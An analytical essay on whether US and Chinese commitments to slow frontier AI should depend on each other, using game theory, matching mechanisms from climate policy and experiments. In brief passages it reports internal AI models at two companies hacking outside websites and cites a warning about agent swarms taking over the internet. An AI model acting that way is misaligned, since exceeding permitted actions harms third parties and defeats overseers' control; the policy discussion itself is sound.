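# National AI commitments that depend on what rival states do

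## What it means to tie a national AI commitment to a rival's conduct

A government can make a *conditional commitment* to limit or slow AI development on its own territory. The commitment takes effect, or grows stronger, only if an event named in advance occurs. It is *reciprocal* if it depends on the conduct of another party that has made a similar promise. Diplomats have used such promises in arms control and climate policy for decades. In AI, the question arises mainly between the United States and China, the two countries that lead in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

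On 8 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the usual reason why a promise to slow down seems to need a condition. "We can't pause," he said at a public event. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Ahead of US–China AI talks that Bessent was due to lead, the Center for American Progress quoted the remark in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) while arguing for a different policy.

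People had begun discussing a pause over the summer. In July, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) reported on a statement by employees of competing AI companies who wanted the government to help build the tools for pacing frontier development. Four days after Bessent spoke, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down together. He said that one company acting voluntarily would not be enough and asked for negotiations with China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) recorded President Trump's view that "Whoever wins AI, wins".

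Bessent's remark is half of a conditional commitment. He predicts that China will not pause and concludes that the US can't either, but he leaves open what the US would do if China did pause. The Center for American Progress saw this gap and raised both the hopeful possibility that Chinese cooperation would change the American calculation and the gloomy one that it wouldn't. If cooperation would change it, there is a deal to look for; otherwise, China's refusal is only a convenient reason for something Washington wants to do anyway.

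His later statements are mildly hopeful. Eight days after the pause remark, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the US was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November Bessent spoke of a relationship built on "balance and reciprocity". He described joint steps there, including an exchange of best practices for testing models before release and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, that are useful but far short of a pause.

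### The parts of a conditional pledge

A complete offer would need terms like those in this invented example. Country A announces that its government will safety-test every model trained on its territory with more than 10²⁶ computing operations before release. It also says it will allow no training run above 10²⁷ operations for twelve months, provided that Country B announces the same cap by 1 March and a joint panel of inspectors confirms every quarter that B is keeping to it. If the panel reports a larger run in B, A's cap ends thirty days later.

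The testing rule is the *floor*, which A will carry out whatever anyone else does. The twelve-month cap is the *conditional part*. The *matching rule* links the two countries' efforts. Here it is a simple exchange of one cap for an identical one, though a more generous rule might have A add two months of restraint for each month that B adds. The *trigger* is the observable fact that puts the cap into effect or releases A from it. In this pledge, B's announcement and the panel's findings together form the trigger.

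The trigger is written in computing operations because outsiders have some hope of detecting and counting computing power, which is physical and comes through a concentrated supply chain. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements and found that most of them regulate models above some amount of training computation. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computation, so one work in the review recommends revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. In the invented pledge, the cap is fixed for a year, so B could obey it fully and still finish the year with a much stronger model than it had at the start.

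Someone also has to judge whether the condition has been met. If A kept that power for itself, B would expect A to claim a breach whenever the cap became inconvenient. A case from 2026 shows how differently two sides can judge the same facts. Before the September talks, a post by the state broadcaster China Central Television said that if the US wanted to talk about rules, it must first prove that the rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress argued that the US had mostly done so already, pointing to state attorneys general's investigations of OpenAI over a hack by its models and an Illinois law that will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. An official in Beijing might be unconvinced by an audit duty that was more than a year away, especially when the federal government was keeping its own framework for reviewing models secret. A condition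 as loosely worded as "prove that your rules work" needs a named judge even more than a numerical cap does.

The last part is the lapse. Under A's pledge, the cap ends after thirty days' notice and the safety tests stay in place. The pledge could instead end the cap at once, give B time to repair the breach, or loosen the cap in proportion to B's overshoot. A fast exit keeps A from falling behind if B cheats. But it also makes false alarms more harmful, because B's cap presumably depends on A's in the same way, so one mistaken report would end both.

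Reciprocal pledges can also fail to start. If A and B each wait for the other, neither acts, even if both are sincere. This is why the invented pledge names a date. Bessent's remark and the Chinese post come close to this deadlock. Bessent's reason for not stopping was that the Chinese wouldn't, and the post called for the Americans to go first. The comparison is imperfect because a broadcaster's post is weaker evidence of a government's position than a minister's own words, although many observers took the post as a signal of Beijing's terms.

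### Pledges that governments write for themselves

Nothing in the example requires a treaty that sets the same duty for everyone. The best-known system of self-written national pledges is the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty that governments adopted in 2015. Each government sets its own emissions target in a nationally determined contribution, and must submit a new one every five years that goes further than the last. It must also report on its progress, but it has no legal duty to reach its target. The pressure to do so comes from publicity and a collective review every five years. Diplomats call this pledge-and-review. Many of the pledges, mostly from poorer countries, include a lower target that the government will pursue with its own resources and a higher one that it offers if it receives money or technology from abroad. Having both lets a country show what it could do with help without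 committing to spend money it doesn't have, and lets donors see what their money is supposed to buy. Some governments have instead made a higher climate target depend on comparable effort by other countries, which is closer to what a reciprocal AI pledge would do.

### A rival's conduct, outside help and danger signs

Conditional commitments can work in quite different ways. A poorer country's pledge to cut emissions if it receives outside help is close to a purchase, because it wants resources and the richer country wants lower emissions. Once the money arrives, the recipient can keep its promise regardless of how the donor runs its own power stations. If the money never comes, the recipient is no worse off for having waited, because it was not competing with the donor.

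In AI policy, a "conditional" commitment is most often one that depends on a danger sign in an AI system. In these "if-then" commitments, a company or government promises that if a model shows some hazardous ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, it will stop development or release until it has adequate safeguards. The "conditional" treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose is of this type. Developers above a computing threshold would have to undergo audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause their work if the risks were unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues warn that competition between states could lead to neglect of safety, but a pause under their treaty would depend on findings about the model rather than on a rival state's conduct.

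The hard question for a danger-sign commitment is therefore the scientific one of whether a model is actually dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues report an argument by Righetti that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model which passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology, for example, may still be unable to help an amateur build a weapon. When a commitment depends on a rival's conduct, the evidence is in another country's data centres, and their owner has reasons to hide it.

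Events in 2026 mixed the two conditions together. In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside websites. Both paused training and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. Each pause was a danger-sign halt, and neither company waited for a competitor to do the same. Amodei's September appeal was for a slowdown that he thought would not work unless others joined. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, answered him as if the two were the same. He wrote that companies with frightening models should slow down, and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (reported by Garekar). He has a point about a company's own hazards, because a developer whose model is likely to harm its customers has reason to hold it back whatever happens in China. But his answer does not address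 the case where the danger comes from whoever continues development.

A pledge can combine conditions. For example, two countries could agree to slow down together once either finds a specified danger. The rest of this discussion covers conditions on a rival's conduct, whether alone or combined with others.

### Two games

Whether a state should restrain itself when it can't be sure what its rival will do depends on what it thinks AI will do to the winner of a race. The tables below use game theory to show these assumptions. Each country either restrains its AI development or races. The numbers rank the results, with the American payoff first, but their exact size is arbitrary.

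The first game is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing gives the US a higher payoff whatever China does. If China holds back, the US gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the US gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. China's payoffs are the same, so both countries race and get 1 each, though both would prefer joint restraint, which gives them 3 each.

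These payoffs are based on the assumption that AI is a prize. A country that reaches the most powerful systems alone can control them and gains more than it would from shared safety. Trump's statement "Whoever wins AI, wins" expresses this assumption. Bessent made a similar point about losing when he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won, as quoted by Gonzalez (2026) in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*.

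The other game is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here racing alone has a payoff of 3, less than the 4 from joint restraint. This assumes that a lone winner still gets some advantage but must live with systems it may be unable to control. Amodei's forecast supports that assumption. He warned that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. A country that believed him would find winning alone less appealing. Trump does not believe it ("The robots are not going to be taking over the world"), so he has little reason to accept these payoffs.

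In the stag hunt, each country does best by matching what the other does, so the US's choice depends on how likely it thinks China is to restrain itself. Call that probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 4*p* to the US on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is worth more only when *p* is above two-thirds. A government that shared all of Amodei's fears, and thought China 60 per cent likely to hold back, would therefore still race.

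Bessent's sentence fits both tables, because in either game the US should race if China races. The games differ only in what the US should do if China stopped, and he gave no answer on that.

### What "I will if you will" changes

Now suppose the US can make an enforceable offer to restrain if China restrains and race otherwise. This rules out the two off-diagonal cells of each table, where one country restrains while the other races. China must then choose between joint restraint and a joint race. Restraint is the rational choice in both games, because it gives China 3 rather than 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and 4 rather than 2 in the stag hunt. If China races anyway, the US races too and gets the same payoff it would have got without the offer. Restraint remains China's rational choice even if the two governments disagree about which game they are in, so long as each prefers joint restraint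 to a joint race.

That argument depends on the offer being enforceable. Suppose China can accept the offer, race in secret, and escape detection with probability *q*; if the US catches it, both race. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating brings China 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, which beats the 3 from honest restraint whenever *q* is above one half. In the stag hunt, cheating brings 2 + *q*, which is at most 3, while honest restraint brings 4. So a country that fears losing control of AI has no reason to cheat, even without inspection. A country that sees AI as a prize will keep its word only if it is inspected, and its rival may not know which kind of country it is.

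No offer of this kind will move a government that prefers the race to joint restraint. A leader sure of winning might value the joint race at 4 in the prisoner's dilemma table, above the 3 for joint restraint, and would then have no reason to agree to restraint even if it could be perfectly enforced. Trump's remark that the US is leading China and that he wants "to keep it that way" may reflect this preference.

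People who study or negotiate such promises hold two competing expectations about them. One is that making a promise conditional reassures both sides. A government that would hold back if its rival did too can safely say so, the rival learns that its restraint will be matched, and both hold back more than either would have alone. The two games support this view because both assume that the alternative is an all-out race, so a conditional offer can only improve matters.

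The other expectation is that conditional commitments will reduce restraint. Restraint comes in degrees, and if each country does only as much as the other, the less willing one sets the level for both. A country that would have paused for six months on its own will pause for only two if it matches a rival that accepts no more. Governments may also reduce what they commit to do regardless of their rivals, to keep something to bargain with, even where acting alone makes sense. The Center for American Progress, for example, wants the US and China to publish their research on controlling AI, but thinks the US might have reason to publish some of its safety practices even if China gave nothing in return, since safer Chinese models would benefit Americans too. A strict reciprocal rule would stop the US from publishing them unilaterally.

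## How matching changes the incentive to hold back

A country usually has more options than racing or holding back completely. It can give up one month of training or three, for example, and a matching rule ties a rival's response to each step of restraint. The rule's effect is easiest to see for a single step.

Let one unit of restraint be a month in which a country trains no model above an agreed size. That country loses research and sales worth *c*. The month also lowers the risk of an accident that would harm both countries, a benefit worth *b* to each. Suppose that *b* < *c* < 2*b*, which makes this another prisoner's dilemma.

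With *c* = 1 and *b* = 0.6, if A stops for a month alone, it gives up 1 and gains 0.6, a net loss of 0.4, while B gains 0.6 without stopping. B faces the same payoffs, so neither stops. If both stopped, each would give up 1 and gain 1.2, a net gain of 0.2.

Now B promises to stop for *m* months for every month that A stops. A's month still costs *c*, but it brings 1 + *m* months of restraint in all, so stopping pays for A when

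*b*(1 + *m*) > *c*.

If B matches A one for one, A gains 0.2. If B adds only half a month, A loses 0.1. A breaks even at a matching rate of *c*/*b* − 1, or about 0.67, and gains at any higher rate.

B also benefits from making the offer. At a rate of 0.7, B gives up 0.7 and receives 1.02, a gain of 0.32, while A gains only 0.02. B would therefore like to offer the lowest rate that persuades A to stop, and A would rather make the offer itself. One-for-one matching gives each side a gain of 0.2. But B would do even better by breaking its word once A has stopped, because it would keep the 0.6 while giving up nothing, so this offer too has to be enforceable.

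### The penalty for falling behind

The same sums would apply to two towns cleaning up a shared river, where neither minds if the other gets ahead. In an AI race, a month that A gives up and B doesn't is also a month in which B gains ground. Let *d* be what A loses for each month by which its restraint exceeds B's. A's gain from stopping becomes

*b*(1 + *m*) − *c* − *d*(1 − *m*).

When *m* = 1, the last term is zero however large *d* is. At any lower rate some of the penalty remains. With the same values of *b* and *c*, A's gain or loss from stopping for a month is:

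| B's matching rate | No penalty | Penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | −0.90 |
| 0.7 | +0.02 | −0.13 |
| 0.9 | +0.14 | +0.09 |
| 1 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

Bessent's remark that the US can't pause because the Chinese won't describes the top row. The more a government fears falling behind, the closer to equal the match must be. The break-even rate rises from 0.67 to 0.82 when the penalty for falling behind is 0.5, and to 0.92 when it is 2. A rate of 0.7 would be just enough for the river towns, but it would leave a country that fears its rival worse off than if it had kept going.

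In this example neither country does anything alone, because every month costs the same. If the early steps are cheap and the later ones expensive, each country will take some of them anyway, and those steps are its floor. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) includes a small case with two regions that each choose an effort between 0 and 1. A region's effort lowers its own payoff by 0.3 times the effort squared, and each unit of effort raises each region's payoff by 0.18. Without negotiation, each region stops at an effort of 0.3, while the best level for the pair is 0.6. With one-for-one matching, each region counts 0.36 for each unit instead of 0.18, because it knows the other will copy it, and so it raises its effort to 0.6. The combined payoff rises from 1.442 to 1.496, less than 4 per cent, but these numbers are for testing a learning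 algorithm and are not estimates of anything real.

### Designs that supply the match

Economists have proposed several ways to turn this arithmetic into a procedure. In Guttman's (1978) *Understanding Collective Action*, the players choose the matching rates themselves. Each player first announces the rate at which it will match what the others give. Once all the rates are known, each player decides on a flat contribution, and the matches follow. If the rates that others offer a player add up to *r*, that player gives up 1/(1 + *r*) instead of 1 for each unit of the public good. If two countries match each other one for one, each gives up 0.5 for a month of restraint. The month is worth 0.6 to each, so both now want to contribute. For identical players with perfect information, Guttman predicted that matching would lead to the best possible level of provision without coercion.

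Guttman (1982), in *A Non-Cournot Model of Voluntary Collective Action*, extended the game to players whose wealth affects how much of the public good they want. Matching is then less profitable and the total falls. The rate players choose approaches one for one as the effect of wealth shrinks to zero. He also tried a version in which one player makes the offer and the other only responds. The proposer got the better share, as B did at a rate of 0.7. Guttman saw no good reason why the other player wouldn't counter with its own offer, so he had both announce their rates at the same time.

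His answer to broken promises was to repeat the game. A player who breaks a promise gains once, but then nobody believes its next offer. This works only if the game has no known last round, and some people think the AI race has a finish line. If a country expects to win within two years, it has little reason to care whether its rival will trust it after that. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) offers a remedy for games with a fixed end. The players build up stakes over time, and cooperation can last to the final round if the game is long enough for the stakes to become large. The basic version punishes any defection by ending all cooperation, which also hurts the players who behaved well. A milder punishment lets some of them keep contributing, but the defector can then free-ride on them, so deterring it requires a larger reward at the end.

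Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, looked for a punishment that the injured side would actually want to carry out. They start from a set of targets that the players have already agreed on. If a player falls short in one period, their rule of linear compensation changes what everyone owes in the next:

new duty = target + (own shortfall − average shortfall) × factor.

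Suppose A and B each owe 10 units of restraint a year and B delivers only 6. B's shortfall is 4, A's is zero, and the average is 2. With a factor of 1.25, B owes 12.5 units the next year and A owes 7.5. If both deliver, their duties go back to 10. Over the two years B has given up 18.5 units and A 17.5, so B has lost slightly more than it gained by cheating. When the countries benefit equally, the factor must be larger than 1/δ, where δ is the weight they put on next year's payoff compared with this year's. If they value next year's payoff at 85 per cent of this year's, a factor of 1.18 is enough.

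The total stays at 20 throughout, and the strategy depends on this. In tit for tat, each side copies the other's last move, so A is supposed to cheat after B cheats. But both would then be better off if they agreed to skip the punishment, and B can foresee that, so the threat doesn't deter it. Under linear compensation, by contrast, A gains from the penalty, and no change to the plan would make both of them better off. Heitzig and colleagues make a related criticism of the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that came before Paris. The protocol added 1.3 times a country's shortfall to that country's obligation for the next period but didn't lower any other country's obligation. The total therefore rose above the best level, which gave everyone a reason to renegotiate, and a country that never made up its shortfall went unpunished.

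Heitzig and colleagues proved that no player or group of players can gain by departing from their strategy. The proof assumes that players learn after each period what everyone else contributed, that contributions can be any size, that the game continues indefinitely, and that an extra unit costs every player the same. In climate policy, a market in emissions permits could equalize that cost. The strategy does not help players agree on targets.

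Some measures are all-or-nothing. For these, Reischmann (2015), in *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods*, proposed that each player say "I will contribute if at least *k* players do". The contributors are then the largest group in which every member's condition is met.

With two countries, this leaves three possible messages: stop regardless, stop only if the other does, and refuse. The conditional message is never worse than the unconditional one, and it avoids the loss of 0.4 if the other side refuses. Refusing is better than the conditional message only if the rival stops regardless, so a government that rules this out can send the conditional message at no risk. The mechanism also removes the deadlock over who goes first, since two conditional messages now produce an agreement.

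Mutual refusal is still an equilibrium, because neither country can change the outcome by itself. Reischmann's case for the mechanism concerns repeated play. In one of his examples, four of five players are contributing, and each player gets back 0.4 for every unit that anyone contributes. If one of the four offers to contribute even when only three do, another can drop out while the remaining three carry on. A player who insists on four contributors prevents this. Reischmann calls such an offer unexploitable, and he proved that if players keep adjusting their offers and make only unexploitable ones, they can settle only on efficient outcomes. *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) extended the idea to graded offers, in which a player will give *x* units if the total reaches *y*.

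The design with the most influence on climate policy replaces separate offers with a common minimum price for carbon emissions. Countries would agree on the price, and each could put it into effect in its own way. Cramton, MacKay and colleagues (2015) summed up the design in the subtitle of *Global Carbon Pricing*, "We Will If You Will". Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft argue in *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation* that a country can accept such a rule in its own interest, because it has to contribute only if all the others follow the rule too.

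Matching can work by having each country propose a minimum, with the lowest proposal binding them all. If A's proposal is the lowest, raising it by one unit also raises B's duty by one unit, so A gives up 1 and gains 1.2. If A's proposal isn't the lowest, raising it changes nothing. A therefore loses nothing by proposing the level it would like everyone to meet. The least willing country sets the level, which is a serious drawback, but no country has to do more than it proposed.

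### Evidence from the laboratory

All these designs assume that players act in their own interest, but real people are often more cooperative. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) measured how much people's cooperation depends on what others do. In the experiment, 44 students in Zurich were put into groups of four and given 20 tokens each. Each token put into a common project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so a selfish student would give nothing. The students filled in a table stating how much they would give for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. In each group, a random draw then made one member's table binding, so the answers could affect what the students earned. The students played only once, so they could not have been trying to build a reputation.

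Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen, or about 30 per cent, gave nothing, whatever the others gave. Another six matched the others up to about half of the tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. Herrmann and Thöni repeated the test in Russia and found about the same share of conditional cooperators as Fischbacher and colleagues had, although the other subjects divided up differently (*Measuring conditional cooperation*, 2009).

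Half of the subjects reciprocated, which gives conditional pledges some support, but most of these conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others did, and only four of the 44 subjects matched the others exactly. Fischbacher and colleagues inferred that cooperation would decline over repeated rounds, as it does in almost all such experiments. People's natural matching rate therefore tends to be below one. If falling behind carries a penalty, holding back can stop being worthwhile at such rates, so rivals would need a rule that holds them to a full match and couldn't rely on goodwill alone.

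There is some evidence that such rules help. Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, had 195 people play in groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, a player either kept ten points or put all ten into a project that returned 0.6 points to each member for every point contributed. Some groups could make conditional offers, while the others could only give or refuse. In a second version, each player had a one-in-five chance of getting nothing from the project and knew only his or her own return. Conditional offers significantly raised contributions in both versions, mainly in the last ten rounds, when contributions under ordinary voluntary giving usually decline. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, add that the theory had predicted every stable outcome they saw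 in the experiment. Guttman also tested his own idea in *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence*, and found that one player's contributions rose with another's and that the combined total fell at first and later recovered.

*Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) reports the largest of these experiments, which compared ways of negotiating. It recruited 500 people in Munich and put them into groups of four. In the main version, the four differed in how much money they had and in how much they gained from each unit the group invested (0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6). Each could decline to join the negotiation. Those who joined had three minutes to exchange proposals before committing.

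In some groups, each member pledged only their own investment, as countries do under the Paris Agreement. Other groups tried to agree unanimously on how much each member would invest. In the rest, each member proposed a minimum for everyone, and the lowest proposal was binding. The table gives average investment as a percentage of the best level for the group.

| | Individual pledges | Tailored common agreement | Uniform minimum |
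|---|---|---|---|
| Different parties, with enforcement | 45 | 48 | 83 |
| Different parties, no enforcement | 34 | 34 | 52 |
| Identical parties, with enforcement | 41 | 58 | 57 |

The uniform minimum did much better when the parties differed. Even without enforcement, it did better than the other two designs did with enforcement. It also didn't discourage participation, since 82 per cent joined the negotiation, compared with 83 per cent for individual pledges. The tailored agreements failed mostly because the negotiators couldn't agree on one. Only 43 per cent of those negotiations succeeded, though the successful ones reached 87 per cent of the best level.

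When the parties were identical, the uniform rule lost its advantage over tailored agreements, because an equal split was obvious to everybody. So the uniform rule seems to help largely by giving people who disagree about fair shares a single number to agree on. The middle row also shows how far investment fell short of pledges when nothing enforced them. Under the uniform rule, people pledged 78 per cent of the best level and invested 52 per cent.

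Schmidt and Ockenfels warn against assuming that governments would behave like their experimental subjects, and note that the number of parties might change the results. They also cite less controlled studies whose results tend to agree with theirs, including *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*.

In these experiments the players act as equals. A conditional offer from a single leader is closer to what a government could announce now, but it has weaker experimental support. *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* (Helland, Hovi and Sælen, 2018) tested such offers in a game with one leader and three followers. It found that a conditional promise may increase contributions if it is credible, or if carrying it out would make a large difference to the followers. Each effect was significant only when the leader did not take a disproportionate share of the gains.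 An American offer to slow down on terms that preserve the American lead would probably have this problem.

The public may not respond to conditions the way players in a game do. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten countries with high carbon emissions to test whether one government's pledge raises support for ambitious climate policy among people elsewhere. They found that only unconditional pledges did. This suggests that a conditional offer won't do much to create pressure from a rival's own citizens. It doesn't contradict the matching result, which is about a party that stands to receive the match and has to decide whether to act.

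### Applying the result to the United States and China

None of these experiments was about AI, and most of the theory was developed for climate change or for public goods in general. AI differs in at least four ways that affect the incentives.

Two countries dominate the field. Under a uniform rule with *n* equal parties, one party's unit of restraint brings *n* units in total, so it pays when *nb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to each party from one unit and *c* is the cost of providing it. If the cost is 1, a benefit of 0.4 is enough with four parties, but with two, each party needs more than 0.5. In the theory that Schmidt and Ockenfels set out, a pair that includes one party with a benefit of 0.4 ends up with a minimum of zero, however much the other party wants a deal. Having only two countries makes negotiation simpler, but each must care more about the shared danger than it would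 in a larger group. A third country would relax this requirement only if its restraint reduced the danger by a comparable amount.

Restraint in AI also tends to be all or nothing, since an offer to halt two-thirds of a training run makes little sense. Reischmann's "if at least two" message suits this case better than Guttman's rates do, while the graded version could handle a cap on computing power. But equal numbers of halted runs need not mean equal restraint. Suppose that halting its largest run sets A back by a full unit, that halting B's largest run sets B back by 0.7, and that the benefits are proportional to these setbacks. If each halts one run, B matches A's restraint at a rate of only 0.7. With a penalty of 0.5, A would lose by this swap, although it looks fair. Timing raises the same difficulty, because A bears the penalty for as long as it has stopped and B hasn't. Linear compensation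 would let A make up the lost ground in the following period, but that is of little use if the race might be over by then.

Effort is also hard to see. In Heitzig and colleagues' model, contributions become public after every period, but a government might hide a training run, so A has to act on the match it expects. If B keeps its word with probability *p* and otherwise does nothing, the expected matching rate is *p*. A needs to be at least 67 per cent sure that B will keep its word when there is no penalty for falling behind, and 82 per cent sure when the penalty is 0.5. In this model, rivalry therefore raises the trust a deal requires, and rivals are the countries least likely to trust each other.

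The two governments may not value restraint equally, and this is the hardest difference to design around. Suppose a month of restraint by either government is worth 0.8 to A, which worries a good deal about losing control of AI, and 0.4 to B, which doesn't. The government that holds back loses 1, so the two together still come out ahead, because the month is worth 1.2 to them combined. Under one-for-one matching, however, B loses 1 and gets only 0.8, so it refuses. The obvious remedy is for A to hold back for more than 1.5 months for each of B's, which leaves B better off. At a rate of 1.6, B's net gain is 0.04 and A's is 0.48 for each month that B holds back.

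Once the penalty for falling behind is restored, it applies to A, because A is giving up more than B. If each month of extra restraint lowers A's payoff by a further 1, A gains only when the rate is below 1.5, while B still gains only when it is above 1.5. No matching rate then leaves both better off. B might accept a lower rate if it valued the lead A was handing over, but A would then be giving up its position in the race in exchange for B's restraint. A could instead offer something else, such as trade concessions or access to technology, but that would be a tailored agreement, the kind that more than half of the negotiating groups in Munich failed to reach.

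## Why the least willing party can set the level

In the Munich experiment, a single refusal was enough to block a tailored agreement. Governments have the same power, because nobody can force a state to sign. In a 1980 book on fisheries in the north-east Atlantic, the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal called the consequence the law of the least ambitious program. If an arrangement needs the agreement of every significant party, joint action will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". If three countries would accept cuts in their catch of up to 50, 30 and 10 per cent, the largest cut all three will sign is 10 per cent.

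*The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz 2006) traces the law to three assumptions. The most important is that a decision needs the consent of every state it applies to. Underdal also assumed that governments judge a proposal by the consequences they expect, and that each cares only about its own payoff. He adds that they consider the proposal on its own merits, which excludes bribes, threats and trades involving other issues.

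The US and China fit the assumption about consent very well, since no third party can outvote either of them, but they fit the assumption about payoffs badly, because each is worse off if it falls behind the other. Neither falls behind if both restrain themselves equally, so rivalry need not lower the level of restraint that both will accept. Rivalry does hinder a deal in which the more willing country does more.

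### Two countries with different limits

Suppose state A would slow its AI development for up to 12 months if state B did the same, and B would match A for up to 4 months. Without a deal, A would slow down for 3 months and B for 1, because each gets some safety from its own restraint. How long each state slows down depends heavily on how they link their promises.

| Arrangement | A's months | B's months | Total |
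|---|---|---|---|
| No linkage | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Common minimum at B's limit | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Strict condition, refused | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor plus matching, accepted | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Floor plus matching, refused | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The common minimum is an example of Underdal's law. A wanted 12 months and gets 4. But A would have done only 3 months alone, and B only 1, so a deal limited by the less willing country can be much better than no deal. The benefit depends on B's limit. If B would accept only 1.5 months, and A cut its own effort to match, the total would be 3 months, less than the 4 they would have done without a deal.

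Under the strict condition, A offers to slow down for 12 months if B does the same, and promises nothing otherwise. B refuses, and because it has made its own single month conditional on A's restraint, neither country slows down. (If A alone had set a condition, B would still slow down for one month and A would not.) A wanted the longest slowdown but gets none because it insisted on the full 12 months from B.

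With a floor, A promises its 3 months whatever happens and offers to go to 4 if B does too. The comparison in the table leaves out how the floor affects B's answer. Apart from that effect, the floor looks like the best design, since it has the same good outcome as the common minimum and loses nothing if B says no.

### Whether a floor gives away leverage

Once A has promised 3 months of restraint, B benefits from them without having to restrain itself. Suppose each month of restraint by either country is worth 3 to A and 1 to B. Suppose also that each country loses half the square of the number of months it restrains itself, so it loses 0.5 from one month, 2 from two and 8 from four.

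These invented figures reproduce the example. Acting alone, A stops after three months and B stops after one, because B would lose another 1.5 from a second month and gain only 1. At four months each, B gains 8 and loses 8, so four months is B's limit if the alternative is that neither country does anything. A's limit, calculated the same way, is 12 months.

| | A's months | B's months | Value to A | Value to B |
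|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No linkage | 3 | 1 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Two months each | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Four months each | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| A matches what B adds to its one month | 4 | 2 | 10 | 4 |

If B can count on A's floor, refusing is worth 3.5 to B. No equal slowdown is worth that much, since even B's favourite, two months each, is worth only 2. B therefore turns down the four-month deal, which it would have accepted if the alternative had been nothing. By these figures, the floor weakens A's bargaining position enough to prevent the deal.

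A can still secure some extra restraint by matching only what B adds. A starts from 3 months and adds one for each month B does beyond its first. B then does best with 2 months, which brings A to 4, and both are better off than with no deal. B would even accept 3 months if A did 5, which gives the same total of 8 months as the common minimum. A always does two months more than B, as it would without a deal, so the extra restraint doesn't widen the gap.

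A could try to do better by threatening to withdraw its floor, but B would have good reason to think A was bluffing, because carrying out the threat while B kept its one month would cut A's payoff from 7.5 to 3. A could make the threat believable by passing a law that forbade any slowdown without a deal, but then a failed negotiation would leave A with nothing. By keeping its floor, A mostly gives up leverage that it could have used only by harming itself. The European Union made this choice in climate policy when it kept a firm target and offered a deeper cut of 30 per cent that it never had to deliver.

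The same figures show why governments may hide what they would accept. B would accept four months each if the alternative were nothing, but it prefers two. If A doesn't know B's limit, B has an incentive to call two months its final offer. A may be tempted to deny that it would do anything alone, so that B thinks it will lose A's three months if it refuses. Bessent's "We can't pause" could be an honest report that the American floor is zero or an opening position, and a Chinese negotiator would have trouble telling which.

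### The case that a common level pulls offers up

People who favour common commitments reply that Underdal's law understates what the least willing country loses by offering little. When the lowest offer binds everybody, as in the design for a common carbon price, a country that offers less also gets less restraint from the others, so it has a reason to offer more.

This effect can be very large. If ten countries with B's payoffs act alone, each does one month of restraint, and the total of ten months is worth 9.5 to each. Under a common minimum, each extra month that a country proposes brings ten months of restraint instead of one, so each would propose ten months, which is worth 50 to each. The least willing party still sets the level, as Underdal expected, but the rule changes what that party wants to propose. The Munich groups whose members differed behaved in a way consistent with this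 argument.

With two countries there is much less to gain, because a month from B brings only one month from A. If B can name the common level, it picks two months. B doubles its effort, but A drops from three months to two, so the total is four, the same as with no linkage. B is also worse off than if A had kept its floor, so it would join only if it believed that A would otherwise do less. The four months in the first table are therefore the most that a common minimum could achieve, and A would have to know B's limit and insist on it.

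### Rules that AI companies have written for themselves

AI companies decide how careful to be while their competitors do the same, and two of them have published rules that tie their own level of caution to their competitors'. In April 2025 OpenAI added such a rule to its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that governs how it handles dangerous abilities in its models. If another developer releases a system with such abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires against the same danger. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

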